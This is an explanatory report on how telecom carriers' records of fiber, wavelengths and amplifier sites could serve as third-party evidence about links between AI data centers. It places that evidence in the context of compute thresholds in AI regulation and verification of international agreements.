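# Telecom carriers as witnesses to the optical links between AI data centers

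## What links AI data centers over long distances, and why would anyone want proof of it?

A long-distance data center link is a set of glass fibers with equipment at each end that turns data into light and back. Cloud companies have used such links for years to copy files between sites and to serve customers. AI developers now also use them to train a single model across several data centers, mostly because one site cannot always supply enough electricity and land. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on what this means for regulators, names OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models trained in more than one data center. The exact distances between those data centers are not public.

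Telecom carriers such as Lumen, Zayo, Verizon or KT, which sell fiber or transmission service, own much of the fiber between AI data centers and sometimes also run the equipment. They therefore know which sites a link joins and how much data it can carry, information that a regulator or treaty partner might want and could not easily get from outside. As far as the public record shows, no government or auditor yet collects this information as evidence about AI training.

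### How data gets from one site to the other

This example uses two invented data centers, A and B, with 700 km of fiber between them and round figures to keep the arithmetic easy. Two pairs of fibers together carry 40 wavelengths of light in each direction, at 800 Gbit/s per wavelength.

A server in A holds several AI chips. When a program there has data to send to B, the server splits it into packets and sends them to a switch, a device that reads each packet's address and forwards it. The packets pass through a few more switches to the edge of the site, where a transponder turns the stream of bits into light of one precise wavelength. Transponders used to fill a shelf, but many are now modules that plug directly into a switch or router.

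Links inside a building can send data by making the light brighter and dimmer. Over hundreds of kilometers, the fiber smears a fast signal of that kind beyond recovery, so long links use coherent optics instead. The transponder encodes data in the amplitude, phase and polarization of the light. The receiver measures all three against its own laser, then removes the distortion by computation. Brodie Gage, writing for the optical equipment maker Ciena, describes plug-in modules that carry 800 Gbit/s this way.

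A single wavelength uses only a small part of a fiber's capacity. Dense wavelength-division multiplexing (DWDM) uses more of it by combining the light of many transponders, each on a slightly different wavelength, in one fiber. The multiplexer that combines them works like a prism in reverse. Each direction normally gets its own fiber, so engineers count fibers in pairs.

Glass also absorbs and scatters light. Ordinary long-distance fiber loses about half of it every 15 km, so only about one part in 10<sup>14</sup> would arrive after 700 km. Operators therefore place an amplifier every 80 km or so, which brightens all the wavelengths without reading their data. The A–B route needs about eight amplifier huts, each on a rented site with a power supply. The line system consists of these amplifiers, plus the filters and optical switches that steer wavelengths. At B, the steps run in reverse.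 A demultiplexer separates the wavelengths, a transponder for each one recovers the bits, and switches pass the packets down to a server. The trip takes about 3.5 milliseconds, since light in glass covers about 200 km per millisecond.

Huts are expensive enough to affect what customers order. According to Gage, buyers of regional links told Ciena to avoid intermediate amplifier sites "at all costs", and the company built a system that crosses one long span without any. Links between regions need huts, and the problem there is how many fibers each hut can serve. Older amplifier systems handle one fiber pair per chassis, while the new routes may hold hundreds of pairs. Gage also says some customers want tens of petabits per second between nearby sites, hundreds of times the capacity of the A–B link. This is a vendor's account of demand for its own products, but it suggests that A–B is a modest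 link by current standards.

### Potential capacity, lit capacity and traffic

People use "capacity" for at least two different things, and sometimes for a third that is not capacity at all.

Lit capacity is the data rate of the transponders now running. For A–B it is 40 × 800 Gbit/s, or 32 Tbit/s each way, with 20 wavelengths on each fiber pair.

Potential capacity is what the same fiber could carry if its user equipped it fully. An 800 Gbit/s wavelength takes up roughly 150 GHz of optical spectrum, and the C-band, which most systems use, is about 4,800 GHz wide. Each pair therefore has room for about 32 wavelengths, so the two A–B pairs together could carry about 51 Tbit/s each way. Adding equipment for a second band, the L-band, would about double this, and Gage presents that doubling as a main selling point of Ciena's regional system. Potential capacity is an estimate that depends on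 the equipment assumed, and it will rise as transponders improve, even if the fiber stays the same.

Traffic is the data that crosses the link in a given period. The A–B link might average 5 Tbit/s in one hour and almost nothing in the next. The light looks nearly the same in both hours, because a coherent transponder keeps transmitting at its full rate and fills any gaps in the data with idle patterns.

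The three can differ widely, and a verifier who mistakes one for another will misjudge the link. Relying on potential capacity leads the verifier to overestimate a barely used link. Relying on a traffic reading can lead them to dismiss a high-capacity link as harmless because traffic was low that day.

### The Fairwater sites

Microsoft's Fairwater project is a real case. In November 2025 the company announced that a new AI data center in Atlanta, in operation since October, had joined a sister site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network, the AI Wide Area Network (AI WAN), that directly connects the Fairwater sites and will later connect others, so that they can train one model together. Microsoft says it built the sites so far apart because of the availability of land and power. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta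 and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* puts the distance at roughly 700 miles (about 1,130 km), compared with 700 km in the invented example.

It is less clear how closely the two sites work together. Microsoft describes "nearly real-time model training" across sites. Data Center Frontier, a trade outlet that discloses using GPT-5 for parts of its article, says pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) typically stays at one site, while reinforcement learning, evaluation and synthetic data generation run wherever there is room. Both accounts could be right about different jobs, but the announcement doesn't give enough detail for an outsider to decide between them.

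The most widely repeated figure from the announcement was 120,000 miles of fiber. This total counts every strand in a cable separately, so the cable route is shorter. A fiber mile is one mile of a single strand, while a route mile is one mile of cable path, however many strands the cable contains. The A–B link, for example, occupies four strands over a 700 km route, which makes 2,800 fiber kilometers. Microsoft's 120,000 fiber miles could be about 170 strands on a single 700-mile route from Wisconsin to Atlanta, 12 strands on each of 10,000 route miles, or less than 140 miles of a thick cable with 864 strands. Microsoft's two accounts give neither a route length nor a strand count, so the capacity between any two sites can't be worked out from the total.

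The accounts also differ on what was new. Microsoft's *Infinite scale*, the engineering post that accompanied the announcement, reports "over 120,000 new fiber miles" delivered across the United States in the previous year. *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber and says that the company built some of the network's cables for this purpose and repurposed others it had acquired years earlier. Perhaps "new" means new to the network. The difference would matter to anyone trying to find AI links through construction permits, because repurposing a cable doesn't require digging a trench.

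The claim that the fiber raised Microsoft's "overall mileage by more than 25%" probably refers to the company's whole cloud network. If 120,000 miles was an increase of just over 25%, Microsoft started with somewhat less than 480,000 miles. That fits the 500,000-plus miles that Microsoft's *Azure networking updates on security reliability and high availability* gives for the whole network. Data Center Frontier applies the 25% to the AI network alone, which would make the AI network almost as large as the whole network.

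The Wisconsin site came into full use only in 2026. TMTPost's *微软美国威斯康星州数据中心投运*, a Chinese news item, reports that Microsoft finished starting up the equipment in April and declared the site fully operational in June. WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026) also dates the completion of the first building to June. The Wisconsin site was therefore still months from full operation when Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that the Fairwater sites "are directly connected to each other". That statement may have been accurate about the fiber, but it didn't establish when the two sites could first train a model together at full strength. A regulator would need that date as well as the date the fiber was connected.

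Lehr (2026) reports in *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More* that construction of a second Wisconsin data center has begun and that the village board has approved up to 15. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images, company disclosures and regulatory filings, puts the Wisconsin site's computing power at the equivalent of 446,000 Nvidia H100 chips and projects about ten times that by the second quarter of 2028. It lists the site under a project called "Microsoft AI WAN". Satellite images show buildings and cooling equipment, but not which buildings a buried cable connects.

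### When do two sites count as one?

Rules for large-scale AI often impose duties only above some amount of computing power. If a rule measures that amount per cluster, it has to define where a cluster ends. Two texts define this boundary in nearly opposite ways.

The first is US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Its section 4.2 obliged anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, its location and its total computing power. Until the Secretary of Commerce wrote a different definition, the text in the Federal Register (2023) applied the duty to any computing cluster that met three conditions:

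- it has "a set of machines physically co-located in a single datacenter";
- the machines are "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s";
- its "theoretical maximum computing capacity" is 10<sup>20</sup> integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

"Transitively" means that if machine 1 connects to machine 2, and machine 2 to machine 3, all three belong together. But the definition covers only machines within a single data center. Epoch AI's figures imply about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for each H100, counting in the 8-bit arithmetic that AI chips do fastest, which puts the threshold near 50,000 chips. If A and B had each held 30,000, their total would have exceeded the threshold by a fifth, but they would not have been reportable, separately or together, whatever the link between them. Under this definition, a carrier's evidence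 about the A–B link would not have affected the legal duty to report a cluster.

The order also required reports on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, regardless of where the training took place, which made this requirement harder to avoid. The single-datacenter condition reappeared in the passage on foreign customers of US cloud companies, where the default test for a model that could assist cyberattacks required both 10<sup>26</sup> operations and training on a co-located cluster. A customer who split a run across two sites could therefore have fallen outside it. None of these provisions is still in force. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records that Executive Order 14148 revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and a further order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review the policies and rules that had followed from the revoked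 order.

The second text is a proposal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk, published a draft treaty written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and keep every "covered chip cluster" in a monitored facility. Article II(13) defines such a cluster as "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" whose "aggregate effective computing capacity" is greater than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

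- they "are physically co-located";
- they "have inter-node aggregate bandwidth", i.e. the sum of bandwidth between distinct hosts or chassis, greater than 25 Gbit/s;
- they "are networked to perform workloads together".

The published sentence runs the parts of its middle condition together rather awkwardly. The online version, *Article II* of If Anyone Builds It, puts dashes around the explanation of bandwidth, making it clear that the 25 Gbit/s applies to the sum.

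Under this definition, co-location is sufficient but no longer necessary. Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so private individuals would not break the rule by accident, yet slow enough to hinder training a model across many small sets of chips. A single A–B wavelength carries 32 times that much. For this definition, it would therefore matter whether a carrier's optical link exists and what it connects, but its exact capacity would hardly matter.

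The draft's networking clause matters mainly for small sites, such as a dozen chips in one city and a dozen in another. It makes little difference for A and B, since each is nearly two thousand times the size needed to be covered on its own. For large sites, a link matters because the draft also limits training runs. Someone could split a forbidden run between A and B and present two sets of records that each looked permissible. A verifier who knew about the link would know to add them up.

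That concern does not depend on MIRI's very low thresholds. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that distributed training could let sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each carry out a large run collectively, so exempting small data centers is risky. For much the same reason, they recommend tracking chips rather than data centers. A rule could also combine a threshold in the tens of thousands of chips, like the executive order's, with a networking clause like the draft's, though neither text contains such a rule. Under it, the invented sites with 30,000 chips each would be reportable only if a sufficient link joined them, and the carrier would know whether one did.

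### Prover, verifier, witness

Scher and Thiergart use "verification" to mean processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks, checking that the declared uses of large-scale computing are what their owners claim and checking that there are no undeclared uses. It proposes six layers of evidence: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors for quantities such as power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Evidence from carriers is not among the six, but it could presumably supplement them in both tasks, by contradicting a declaration that two sites work separately or by pointing to a site that nobody had declared.

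*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) presents a small prototype that monitors the traffic between AI servers. The paper calls the organization under inspection the prover and the auditor the verifier. For a link between sites, the prover is the company whose data centers are in question, and the verifier may be a regulator, an auditor or another state. In the paper's design, the prover installs the verifier's monitoring software and then attests that the reported figures are accurate and complete. An attestation is a signed statement whose origin and integrity the verifier can check. Attestations range from little more than the prover's word to figures signed by secure hardware, so that later tampering can be detected.

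A carrier would serve as a witness, a third party whose statement or equipment gives the verifier evidence about the prover. The prover would then no longer supply all the evidence about itself. How much evidence the carrier can provide depends on the contract, because it may run all of the optical equipment on a link or lease out only the fiber and see almost nothing.

A carrier might attest to a link's endpoints and its capacity. The endpoint claim would be that the link connects building A to building B. The capacity claim would have to specify whether the capacity is lit or potential. "Forty wavelengths of 800 Gbit/s were running between A and B on March 1" is a claim about lit capacity. "The two fiber pairs have room for about 64" is a claim about potential capacity, and it rests on assumptions about equipment that the carrier would have to state. Neither claim covers the traffic on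 the link or its purpose.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin require any attestation in their scheme to establish that the monitoring covers every link between the servers and that nobody has altered the figures. A signature from the carrier's equipment could help establish that the figures are unaltered. Establishing that every link is covered is harder for a carrier than for the prover, because the prover knows which links it has bought. The company that sells the A–B link can vouch for those two fiber pairs, but a competitor may have sold the same customer two more.

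## Who owns each part of a link, and what can each owner see?

A long link has three parts that can belong to different companies: the fiber, the line system that amplifies and routes the light, and the transponders at the ends. The company that runs the transponders knows how much capacity is lit. A company that owns only the fiber knows where the link goes and how many strands it has, but normally not whether any of them carry light.

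The table lists six ways to divide these parts, from services the carrier runs to fiber the developer owns. The customer is the AI developer or cloud company, i.e. the prover. The entries are inferences from contracts and vendors' descriptions of who runs which equipment, and a negotiated contract may differ.

| Arrangement | Carrier owns | Customer owns | Endpoints | Potential capacity | Lit capacity | Traffic |
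|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet or optical transport service | Glass, amplifiers, transponders, switches | Its own routers | Known | Ordered rate only | Known | Known for Ethernet, sometimes for optical transport |
| Wavelength service | Glass, amplifiers, transponders | Its own routers | Known | Ordered rate only | Known | Sometimes known |
| Network run for one customer | Usually glass, amplifiers, transponders | Its own routers | Known | Known | Known | Sometimes known |
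| Spectrum service | Glass, amplifiers | Transponders | Known | Estimate from the width of the slice | Estimate from the light | Not known |
| Dark fiber | Glass | Amplifiers, transponders | Known | Estimate from the strand count | Not known | Not known |
| Fiber the developer owns | Nothing | Everything | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |

"Ordered rate only" means that the line may have room for more wavelengths, but the carrier could sell that room to anyone.

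A carrier's records show where it hands the link over, which is not always the building with the AI chips. Under *Dark Fiber* (2022), Verizon's standard terms for that product, Verizon's responsibility ends at a "demarcation point". If the customer rents space in someone else's data center, the landlord may let Verizon come only as far as a shared connection room. GÉANT (2023), which runs the backbone for Europe's research networks, likewise ends each wavelength at the hosting provider's distribution frame. From there the customer could extend the link over another company's fiber to a site 20 km away, and the carrier's records would still show the first building.

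### Services the carrier runs

In an Ethernet service, the customer's router passes packets to the carrier's switch, and the carrier delivers them at the other end. The switch counts the traffic through each port, so the carrier knows the traffic volume as well as the contracted rate. Encryption would hide the content but not the volume. The contracted rate can overstate the bandwidth a customer gets. Under Zayo's *Ethernet and IP Services Schedule*, a "standard" service shares oversubscribed bandwidth with other customers, and Zayo does not assure the contracted rate when the network is congested.

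Few large training sites would have a reason to buy carrier Ethernet. ACG Research's *TCO for Dark Fiber Carrier Ethernet Wavelength Services for DCI* notes that carriers typically sell it in increments of 100 Gbit/s or less. The hypothetical A–B link from the previous section, at 32 Tbit/s, would need 320 circuits of 100 Gbit/s each. In an optical transport service, the carrier wraps the customer's signal in fixed-rate frames without switching the packets inside, and sees the traffic only if its equipment also counts those packets.

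With a wavelength service, the customer hands over an ordinary short-range optical signal, and the carrier's transponder puts it on one wavelength for the long route. The carrier knows the lit capacity exactly because it sold the wavelength at a fixed data rate and runs the transponder. That would change if customers plugged their own coherent modules directly into the carrier's line. The European carrier Colt has had few requests for this so far, according to Cignal AI's *Replay, Summary and Slides Available* (2026), a summary of a webinar with three carriers and Ciena.

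Carriers now sell wavelengths fast enough for AI sites. In October 2026 KT launched "AI-dedicated" lines of 400 and 800 Gbit/s in South Korea, up from a previous limit of about 100 Gbit/s. *KT’s 800 Gbps “AI-Dedicated Lines” for AI Data-Center Interconnects* (IEEE ComSoc) reports that KT designs the routes and equipment for each customer's data centers, so it should know the endpoints well. A–B would need 40 of the 800 Gbit/s lines.

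Even here, adding up the orders can overstate a link's working capacity. KT plans to offer two separate paths between sites, so that service continues if one fails. GÉANT's customers can also buy two wavelengths on different routes between the same sites, keep one on standby, and do the switching themselves. Two 800 Gbit/s wavelengths might therefore provide 1.6 Tbit/s of working capacity, or 800 Gbit/s and a spare. The carrier can attest that both are lit, but it may not know how the customer uses them.

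Customers that need many wavelengths can have a carrier build and run a dedicated optical network for them, called a managed optical fiber network (MOFN). Arelion's *Managed Optical Fiber Network* dates that carrier's own version to 2012, before the name was in use. The buyers are mostly hyperscalers, the few companies with the largest clouds. Zayo said in the webinar that above roughly 6.4 Tbit/s, or eight wavelengths of 800 Gbit/s, such a network is the only way for a customer to grow while controlling its own asset. Zayo sells these networks, so the threshold is partly a sales argument, but A–B's capacity is five times that figure.

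The carrier can see potential capacity better in this arrangement than with a single wavelength on a shared line, because the fiber has one user and the carrier designed the system. Lit capacity may also be close to potential capacity. Cignal AI reports that customers increasingly fill these fibers on the first day instead of adding wavelengths over several years.

Ownership is less clear-cut than the table suggests. In India, the hyperscaler often chooses the technology and pays for the equipment, while the carrier builds and manages the network. Zayo lets some customers take over the network once they have learned to run it. At the start of such a contract, the carrier could attest to lit capacity, but by the end it might know only about the fiber. For evidence, what matters is who operates the transponders on the date in question, regardless of who paid for them.

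Carriers already share some of what they see. Ciena offers hyperscalers a read-only feed that combines data from several carriers' networks. A verifier could perhaps receive a similar feed, although nobody appears to have proposed it. But each carrier chooses what data to include, which would be a serious weakness if the feed were used as evidence.

### Spectrum services

In a spectrum service, the carrier owns the amplifiers and the customer owns the transponders. GÉANT's *SCS Service Definition* (2022) describes the service as a slice of optical spectrum in which customers add wavelengths whenever they need capacity. Ciena's *Managed Optical Fiber Networks (MOFN)* describes a single-customer version, in which the carrier builds a dedicated line system and the hyperscaler adds its own transponders over time. The customer doesn't have to order each new wavelength from the carrier, so the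 carrier's sales records would not show when lit capacity grew.

The carrier's equipment might monitor the light from each customer, since too strong a signal from one can disturb the others' signals. *Alien Wavelengths to Shared Spectrum*, from the optical equipment maker Ribbon, says the line system monitors the power of the customer's wavelengths and reduces it where necessary. A contributor to *Alien Waves*, a discussion among network operators, describes controlling the total optical power as a security matter on shared submarine cables.

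Power readings can show that a wavelength is present and how wide it is, but they give only an estimate of its data rate. *Alien waves* (Evans, 2021) gives the example of a customer that wants 250 GHz of spectrum to use as it likes. At the density of the A–B link, where 800 Gbit/s takes about 150 GHz, that spectrum could carry about 1.3 Tbit/s. If the transponders were set to a more robust format for a longer route, it might carry half as much. Evans also says operators rarely grant such free use except to networks they trust, because of the risks.

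### Dark fiber

A customer that buys dark fiber gets the glass strands and supplies everything else, including the optics. It can lease the strands for a few years or acquire an indefeasible right of use (IRU), a long-term right to particular strands that often lasts 20 years or more and works much like ownership. Qwest's 1996 *Indefeasible Right of Use Agreement* with WorldCom excludes "any electronic or optronic equipment" from the rights it grants, and leases today exclude the same equipment.

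The paperwork nonetheless describes each link in detail. An order under Verizon's terms names the two customer locations and gives the estimated route and its length. Each pair of locations counts as a separate service, even when one order covers several pairs. Under the *Dark Fiber Lease Product Rider* (2023) of FiberLight, a smaller US carrier, the order also states the number of strands, and FiberLight gives the customer drawings of the route as built.

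Carriers also test the strands before handing them over. FiberLight tests every fiber from both ends, partly with an optical time-domain reflectometer (OTDR), which maps a fiber's length and faults from reflected light. Verizon saves the traces electronically under names that identify the fiber and its endpoints, so "sgfdlbn5.096" would hold the test of fiber 96 from Springfield to Lebanon. Verizon also labels each fiber where it terminates with the fiber's number and far endpoint. A verifier could compare the order, drawings, test files and labels, so a false claim about a route would have to match all four.

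From these records a carrier can estimate potential capacity, which for A–B was about 51 Tbit/s each way in the C-band. This is an upper limit on actual use, since the customer might light one wavelength, fill both pairs, or leave them unlit for years as a reserve. The records also include the date billing began, which is when the customer could first use the fiber, but not necessarily when it did.

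Verizon's outage rules show that a carrier needs to know little about the light in a customer's fiber. An outage "begins" when the customer reports it, even if the fiber failed earlier. The customer is supposed to include its own OTDR results with the report. Verizon may light the fiber for testing, but it may have to disconnect the customer's equipment first and must contact the customer to coordinate this. Verizon therefore could not check secretly or continuously whether a strand was in use.

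Two other clauses let Verizon learn slightly more. It can ask the customer for information showing compliance with the restrictions on use, which mainly require lawful purposes and forbid resale. However, the answer would be the prover's own statement, unsupported by measurement. Verizon also promises that if a damaged cable serves several customers, it will restore fibers in use before inactive ones. To do that, it must find out which fibers are in use, at least during a repair.

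Operators described the same practice in *Outsourced NOC Solutions*, a June 2020 discussion on the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG). Rod Beck, who was helping to start a dark fiber network in the northeastern United States, asked how to monitor it for cuts. He wondered whether to light one pair and watch for interruptions, so that he wouldn't learn about damage from an angry customer. James Jun, who leases dark fiber, replied that among the major providers in the region "the customer is the monitoring system", and that one large provider asked its customers to take OTDR measurements for it. Jun did not want carrier equipment on strands he leased, partly because every added component weakens the signal.

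Others in the thread partly disagreed. Cohen (2020), in *Outsourced NOC Solutions*, said some dark fiber providers in the Northeast used monitoring hardware on at least part of their networks. Another contributor recommended a unit that monitors up to 64 fibers over distances of up to 160 km, using a wavelength that does not interfere with customers' signals. But according to Cohen, monitoring a particular customer's pair was "pretty rare". Providers generally kept a spare strand for monitoring and used it to judge the whole cable. Tom Beecher, another buyer, would have considered a device on a leased pair only with full specifications and extensive tests.

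The spare strand can make a carrier look better informed than it is. If a digger cuts the cable, the spare strand is cut too, and the carrier can locate the break. But the spare strand is unaffected when the customer turns on 40 wavelengths in the neighboring strands. A carrier with a modern monitoring system could therefore attest that a cable was intact on a given day without knowing whether its customer was using it.

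The mailing-list evidence comes from only a few engineers, who were writing about one region before the AI building boom. Later documents are consistent with their account. Verizon's 2022 terms still rely on the customer to report outages, and the 2026 webinar summary describes dark fiber as the option in which the customer runs everything. Jun also pointed out that equipment makers had begun to build fault location into the customer's own line equipment, which gives carriers even less reason to add theirs. There seems to be no public count of how many leased strands carriers monitor today.

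For a carrier to measure light on dark fiber for a verifier, someone would have to change the contract or the law to let the carrier install a device. The buyers in the thread objected to attenuation and surprises, so a device with published specifications might satisfy some of them. A device that reports to a regulator would presumably raise other objections too.

### What amplifier huts may reveal

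On long dark fiber routes, whoever rents out space for the amplifiers is one more source of information. The customer owns the amplifiers, but it needs a site for them every 80 km or so and usually can't use its own buildings, so it rents space along the route. *Exhibit 10.7*, a long-haul fiber contract, includes designated space in the amplifier and regeneration sites but excludes the optical equipment. Even Jun, who wanted nothing else from a fiber provider, wanted it to supply power at these sites.

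FiberLight supplies power, backup power and cooling for the hut space it rents to customers, escorts them when they visit, and lets them put up a plaque identifying their equipment. A carrier could probably tell from records of these services when a customer installed its amplifiers, when they first drew power, and when technicians came back with more equipment. This is an inference from the contract, as no carrier is known to have used its hut records as evidence. The start date would be useful. When Microsoft announced the Fairwater link, for instance, it did not say when the two sites could first work together at full strength.

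The carrier could learn much less about lit capacity from hut records. An amplifier boosts all the wavelengths in a fiber at once, and much of its power goes to electronics that run regardless of how many there are, so it would be hard to tell 10 wavelengths from 30. The carrier might notice a second set of amplifiers for the L-band and infer that potential capacity had about doubled.

Rack counts are also becoming a less reliable guide to fiber counts, because manufacturers are packing amplifiers more densely for the new AI routes. Tata Communications, an Indian carrier, told the same webinar that it was working toward 160 fiber pairs per rack, so a single rack could then serve as few as two pairs or as many as 160. Ciena says the denser amplifiers would also let a carrier offer a shared "lit fiber" service. A carrier that owned the shared amplifiers could measure the light itself.

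Ownership of the amplifier huts varies by route. Zayo owns all 13 amplifier sites, about one every 70 km, on a 622-mile (1,001 km) dark fiber route from Umatilla through Prineville to Reno. Shorter links may have none. Meta's initial AI links need no intermediate amplifiers, which become necessary beyond about 150 km. If dark fiber connected two large sites 100 km apart, the carrier would have its orders, drawings and test files, but no huts to inspect.

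### Fiber the developer owns

When a developer owns the cable, no carrier has to be involved. Microsoft says it built some of the cables in its AI network itself. But a carrier might have built the cable for the developer, or might own the duct it runs through. The carrier FiberLight, for example, offers in its terms to install ducts and fiber at negotiated prices. A carrier in either position would have construction records or a duct lease, which would show that a cable existed at a certain time but not what its owner later connected to it.

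### What AI builders buy

Public deals from the past two years point mainly toward dark fiber, at least in the United States. Verizon said on its second-quarter earnings call in July 2026 that Google would use Verizon's dark fiber to connect data centers, in a contract worth "well in excess of a billion dollars". Fierce Network's *Verizon touts $1B deal with Google to connect AI data centers* quotes analysts who weren't sure what Verizon was selling. David Barden of New Street Research asked whether the business was construction or resale of existing capacity. Peter Supino of Wolfe Research noted that the billions of dollars were totals over contracts of unknown length. Neither the routes nor the number of strands is public.

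Under its standard terms, Verizon could attest to the endpoints and strands of the Google links, but to almost nothing about the light they carry. The Google contract may differ, since even the standard terms give precedence to the individual order. Verizon had already announced a deal with Amazon Web Services (AWS) in November 2025. Reuters' *Verizon, AWS expand tie up with new fiber network to power AI applications* (2025) describes it as a deal to build high-capacity fiber routes between AWS data centers. That description doesn't establish who lights the fiber.

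Zayo's program with the chipmaker Nvidia, announced in August 2026, involves about 8,000 route miles (12,900 km). Data Center Frontier's *Zayo, NVIDIA Build the Long-Haul Backbone for Distributed AI* reports that about 3,000 miles are on six new routes, such as Atlanta to Ashburn and Omaha to Chicago. The other 5,000 or more are overbuilds, which add fiber along 10 corridors where Zayo already has a network. A verifier who searched only for new corridors would miss more than half of the program. Zayo will own and operate the infrastructure and keep some of it for future customers. The users' identities and the split between dark fiber and lit services are not public, so readers can infer little from the announcement about what Zayo will be able to see.

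Zayo's *Organizations That Treat Networks as an AI Afterthought Will Struggle*, a press release on the company's 2026 Bandwidth Report, covers the purchases of nearly 6,000 customers in 2025. Demand for long-haul dark fiber doubled in a year, and data center companies bought 2.6 times as much wavelength capacity as the year before. Hyperscalers and carriers made 95% of all long-haul fiber purchases, though Zayo's *The AI Bandwidth Gap Is Here* gives that figure for dark fiber specifically.

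The 95% combines two kinds of buyer, hyperscalers and carriers, and Zayo's summary figures don't show how much belongs to each. The split matters because a hyperscaler that buys dark fiber will probably light it itself, in which case no carrier sees the light. If a carrier buys the fiber, it may light it and sell wavelengths to a hyperscaler, and that carrier then sees a great deal.

Lumen's contracts are larger in total, but the reported totals don't separate dark fiber from services that Lumen runs. The company sells what it calls a Private Connectivity Fabric and supplies private connections to Amazon, Google Cloud, Meta and Microsoft. About 15 customers accounted for the first $9 billion of these contracts, according to Fierce Network's *Lumen says neoclouds now fuel its enterprise growth*. Babu, writing for Reuters, reported another $1 billion in October 2025, mostly from one unnamed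 client, which took the total past $10 billion. Converge Digest's *Lumen Reports $2.5B in New Private Connectivity Fabric Contracts* (2026) gives a figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 that may include the October deals. The small number of customers suggests that a verifier interested in Lumen's largest links would have a short list to ask about.

In an October 2025 engineering post, Meta, a buyer of optical links, described those that join several of its data centers into one AI cluster. Each fiber pair carries 64 wavelengths of 800 Gbit/s, for a total of 51.2 Tbit/s, and Meta adds pairs until it has the capacity it wants. A single pair of sites now needs twice the capacity of the global backbone Meta built over the previous 10 years. This usually requires laying new fiber.

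The change most relevant to a witness is that Meta has replaced the separate transponders in its buildings with modules that plug into its routers. Data on the state of each wavelength therefore comes from the same machines that direct Meta's traffic. A carrier that supplied the fiber would have no access to those routers. A verifier that wanted transponder readings would have to ask for access to the prover's routers, which is more sensitive than access to separate optical equipment.

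Cignal AI reports that hyperscalers in North America prefer to buy dark fiber and build their own networks, while in Europe they depend more on carriers to get across many borders. India requires a license to lay fiber, which makes a carrier a mandatory partner. Carriers could therefore probably say more about links in Mumbai than in Ohio, for reasons unrelated to AI policy. Even in North America, the preference for building is not universal. In one recent quarter, three of Ciena's five largest customers by capacity were traditional carriers.

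We can conclude from these deals that dark fiber is a common choice for large AI links in the United States, but we can't calculate a market share or the fraction of those links that a carrier could measure. Companies announce the deals they want investors to hear about, and they give values in dollars over many years, which can't be converted into capacity. Zayo's percentages cover only its own customers, and fiber that a developer builds for itself never appears as a carrier sale. Much of the fiber will also carry ordinary cloud traffic, and *Connecting the AI Revolution* (Mauldin, 2026) finds no simple, uniform answer to how much long-haul bandwidth AI will need.

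### When the seller doesn't run the fiber

The carrier on the contract may not own the cable. FiberLight reserves the right to obtain any part of a route from other owners, by lease, sublease or indefeasible right of use (IRU), instead of building it. Verizon defines its system to include cable "owned, leased or controlled" by Verizon. Under Zayo's *Fifth Amendment to the Indefeasible Right of Use Agreement*, tw telecom, another carrier with its own customers, uses Zayo's dark fiber.

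Mergers make these chains harder to follow. In 1996, Qwest granted fiber rights to WorldCom. Qwest is now part of Lumen, and WorldCom became MCI, which Verizon bought. If any of those rights are still in force, Verizon may be selling the use of strands in cables that belong to Lumen, one of its main competitors. Some sellers own no fiber. In the NANOG thread, Beecher described Beck's company as primarily a broker, and Beck said the construction firm that built the network would also repair it.

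Suppose carrier X sells the two A–B pairs to the developer but owns only the first 400 km of the route and leases the remaining 300 km from carrier Y. X knows both endpoints and the customer's name, but it relies on Y for information about the last 300 km. Y knows exactly where its own cable runs, but its customer is X. Y's records may show a link from a splice point in a field to building B, so Y might never learn that data center A exists.

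Even if X and Y both reported honestly, each would report two fiber pairs into B, and a verifier who added the reports would count four. To avoid this, the carriers would need a common way to identify strands, and each would have to say which strands it had leased from someone else. A verifier could also miss part of the link. If only Y had to report, because only Y owned a cable in the verifier's country, its report would show a link from B but not where the link ended.

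The chain can also include several kinds of service. Y might own the fiber, X might light it, and a third carrier might sell the wavelengths to the developer under its own name. Y would then know the route, X the lit capacity and the third carrier the customer. A large customer may also spread its purchases among carriers, which leaves each with records of only part of the network. IEEE ComSoc's *Verizon to build new, long-haul, high-capacity fiber pathways* notes that AWS also uses Lumen, Zayo, AT&T and others, partly so that one failure can't disconnect its data centers.

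## What does a link's capacity reveal about joint training?

Two sites that train one model by the usual method exchange terabits of data every few seconds, so a verifier can estimate how much capacity they need. If a carrier attests to that much capacity, the verifier knows that the sites could train together. The verifier will find it harder to tell whether they do, because cloud companies have other uses for large links, and some kinds of training need only small ones.

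### What the sites send each other

A model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure its errors and calculate a gradient, which is a set of small corrections, one for every weight. The simplest way to use two sites is data parallelism, in which A and B each hold a full copy of the model and process different halves of the batch. Because their gradients differ, the sites exchange them, average the two and apply the result to both copies. Without that exchange, the company would end up with two different models, each trained on half the data.

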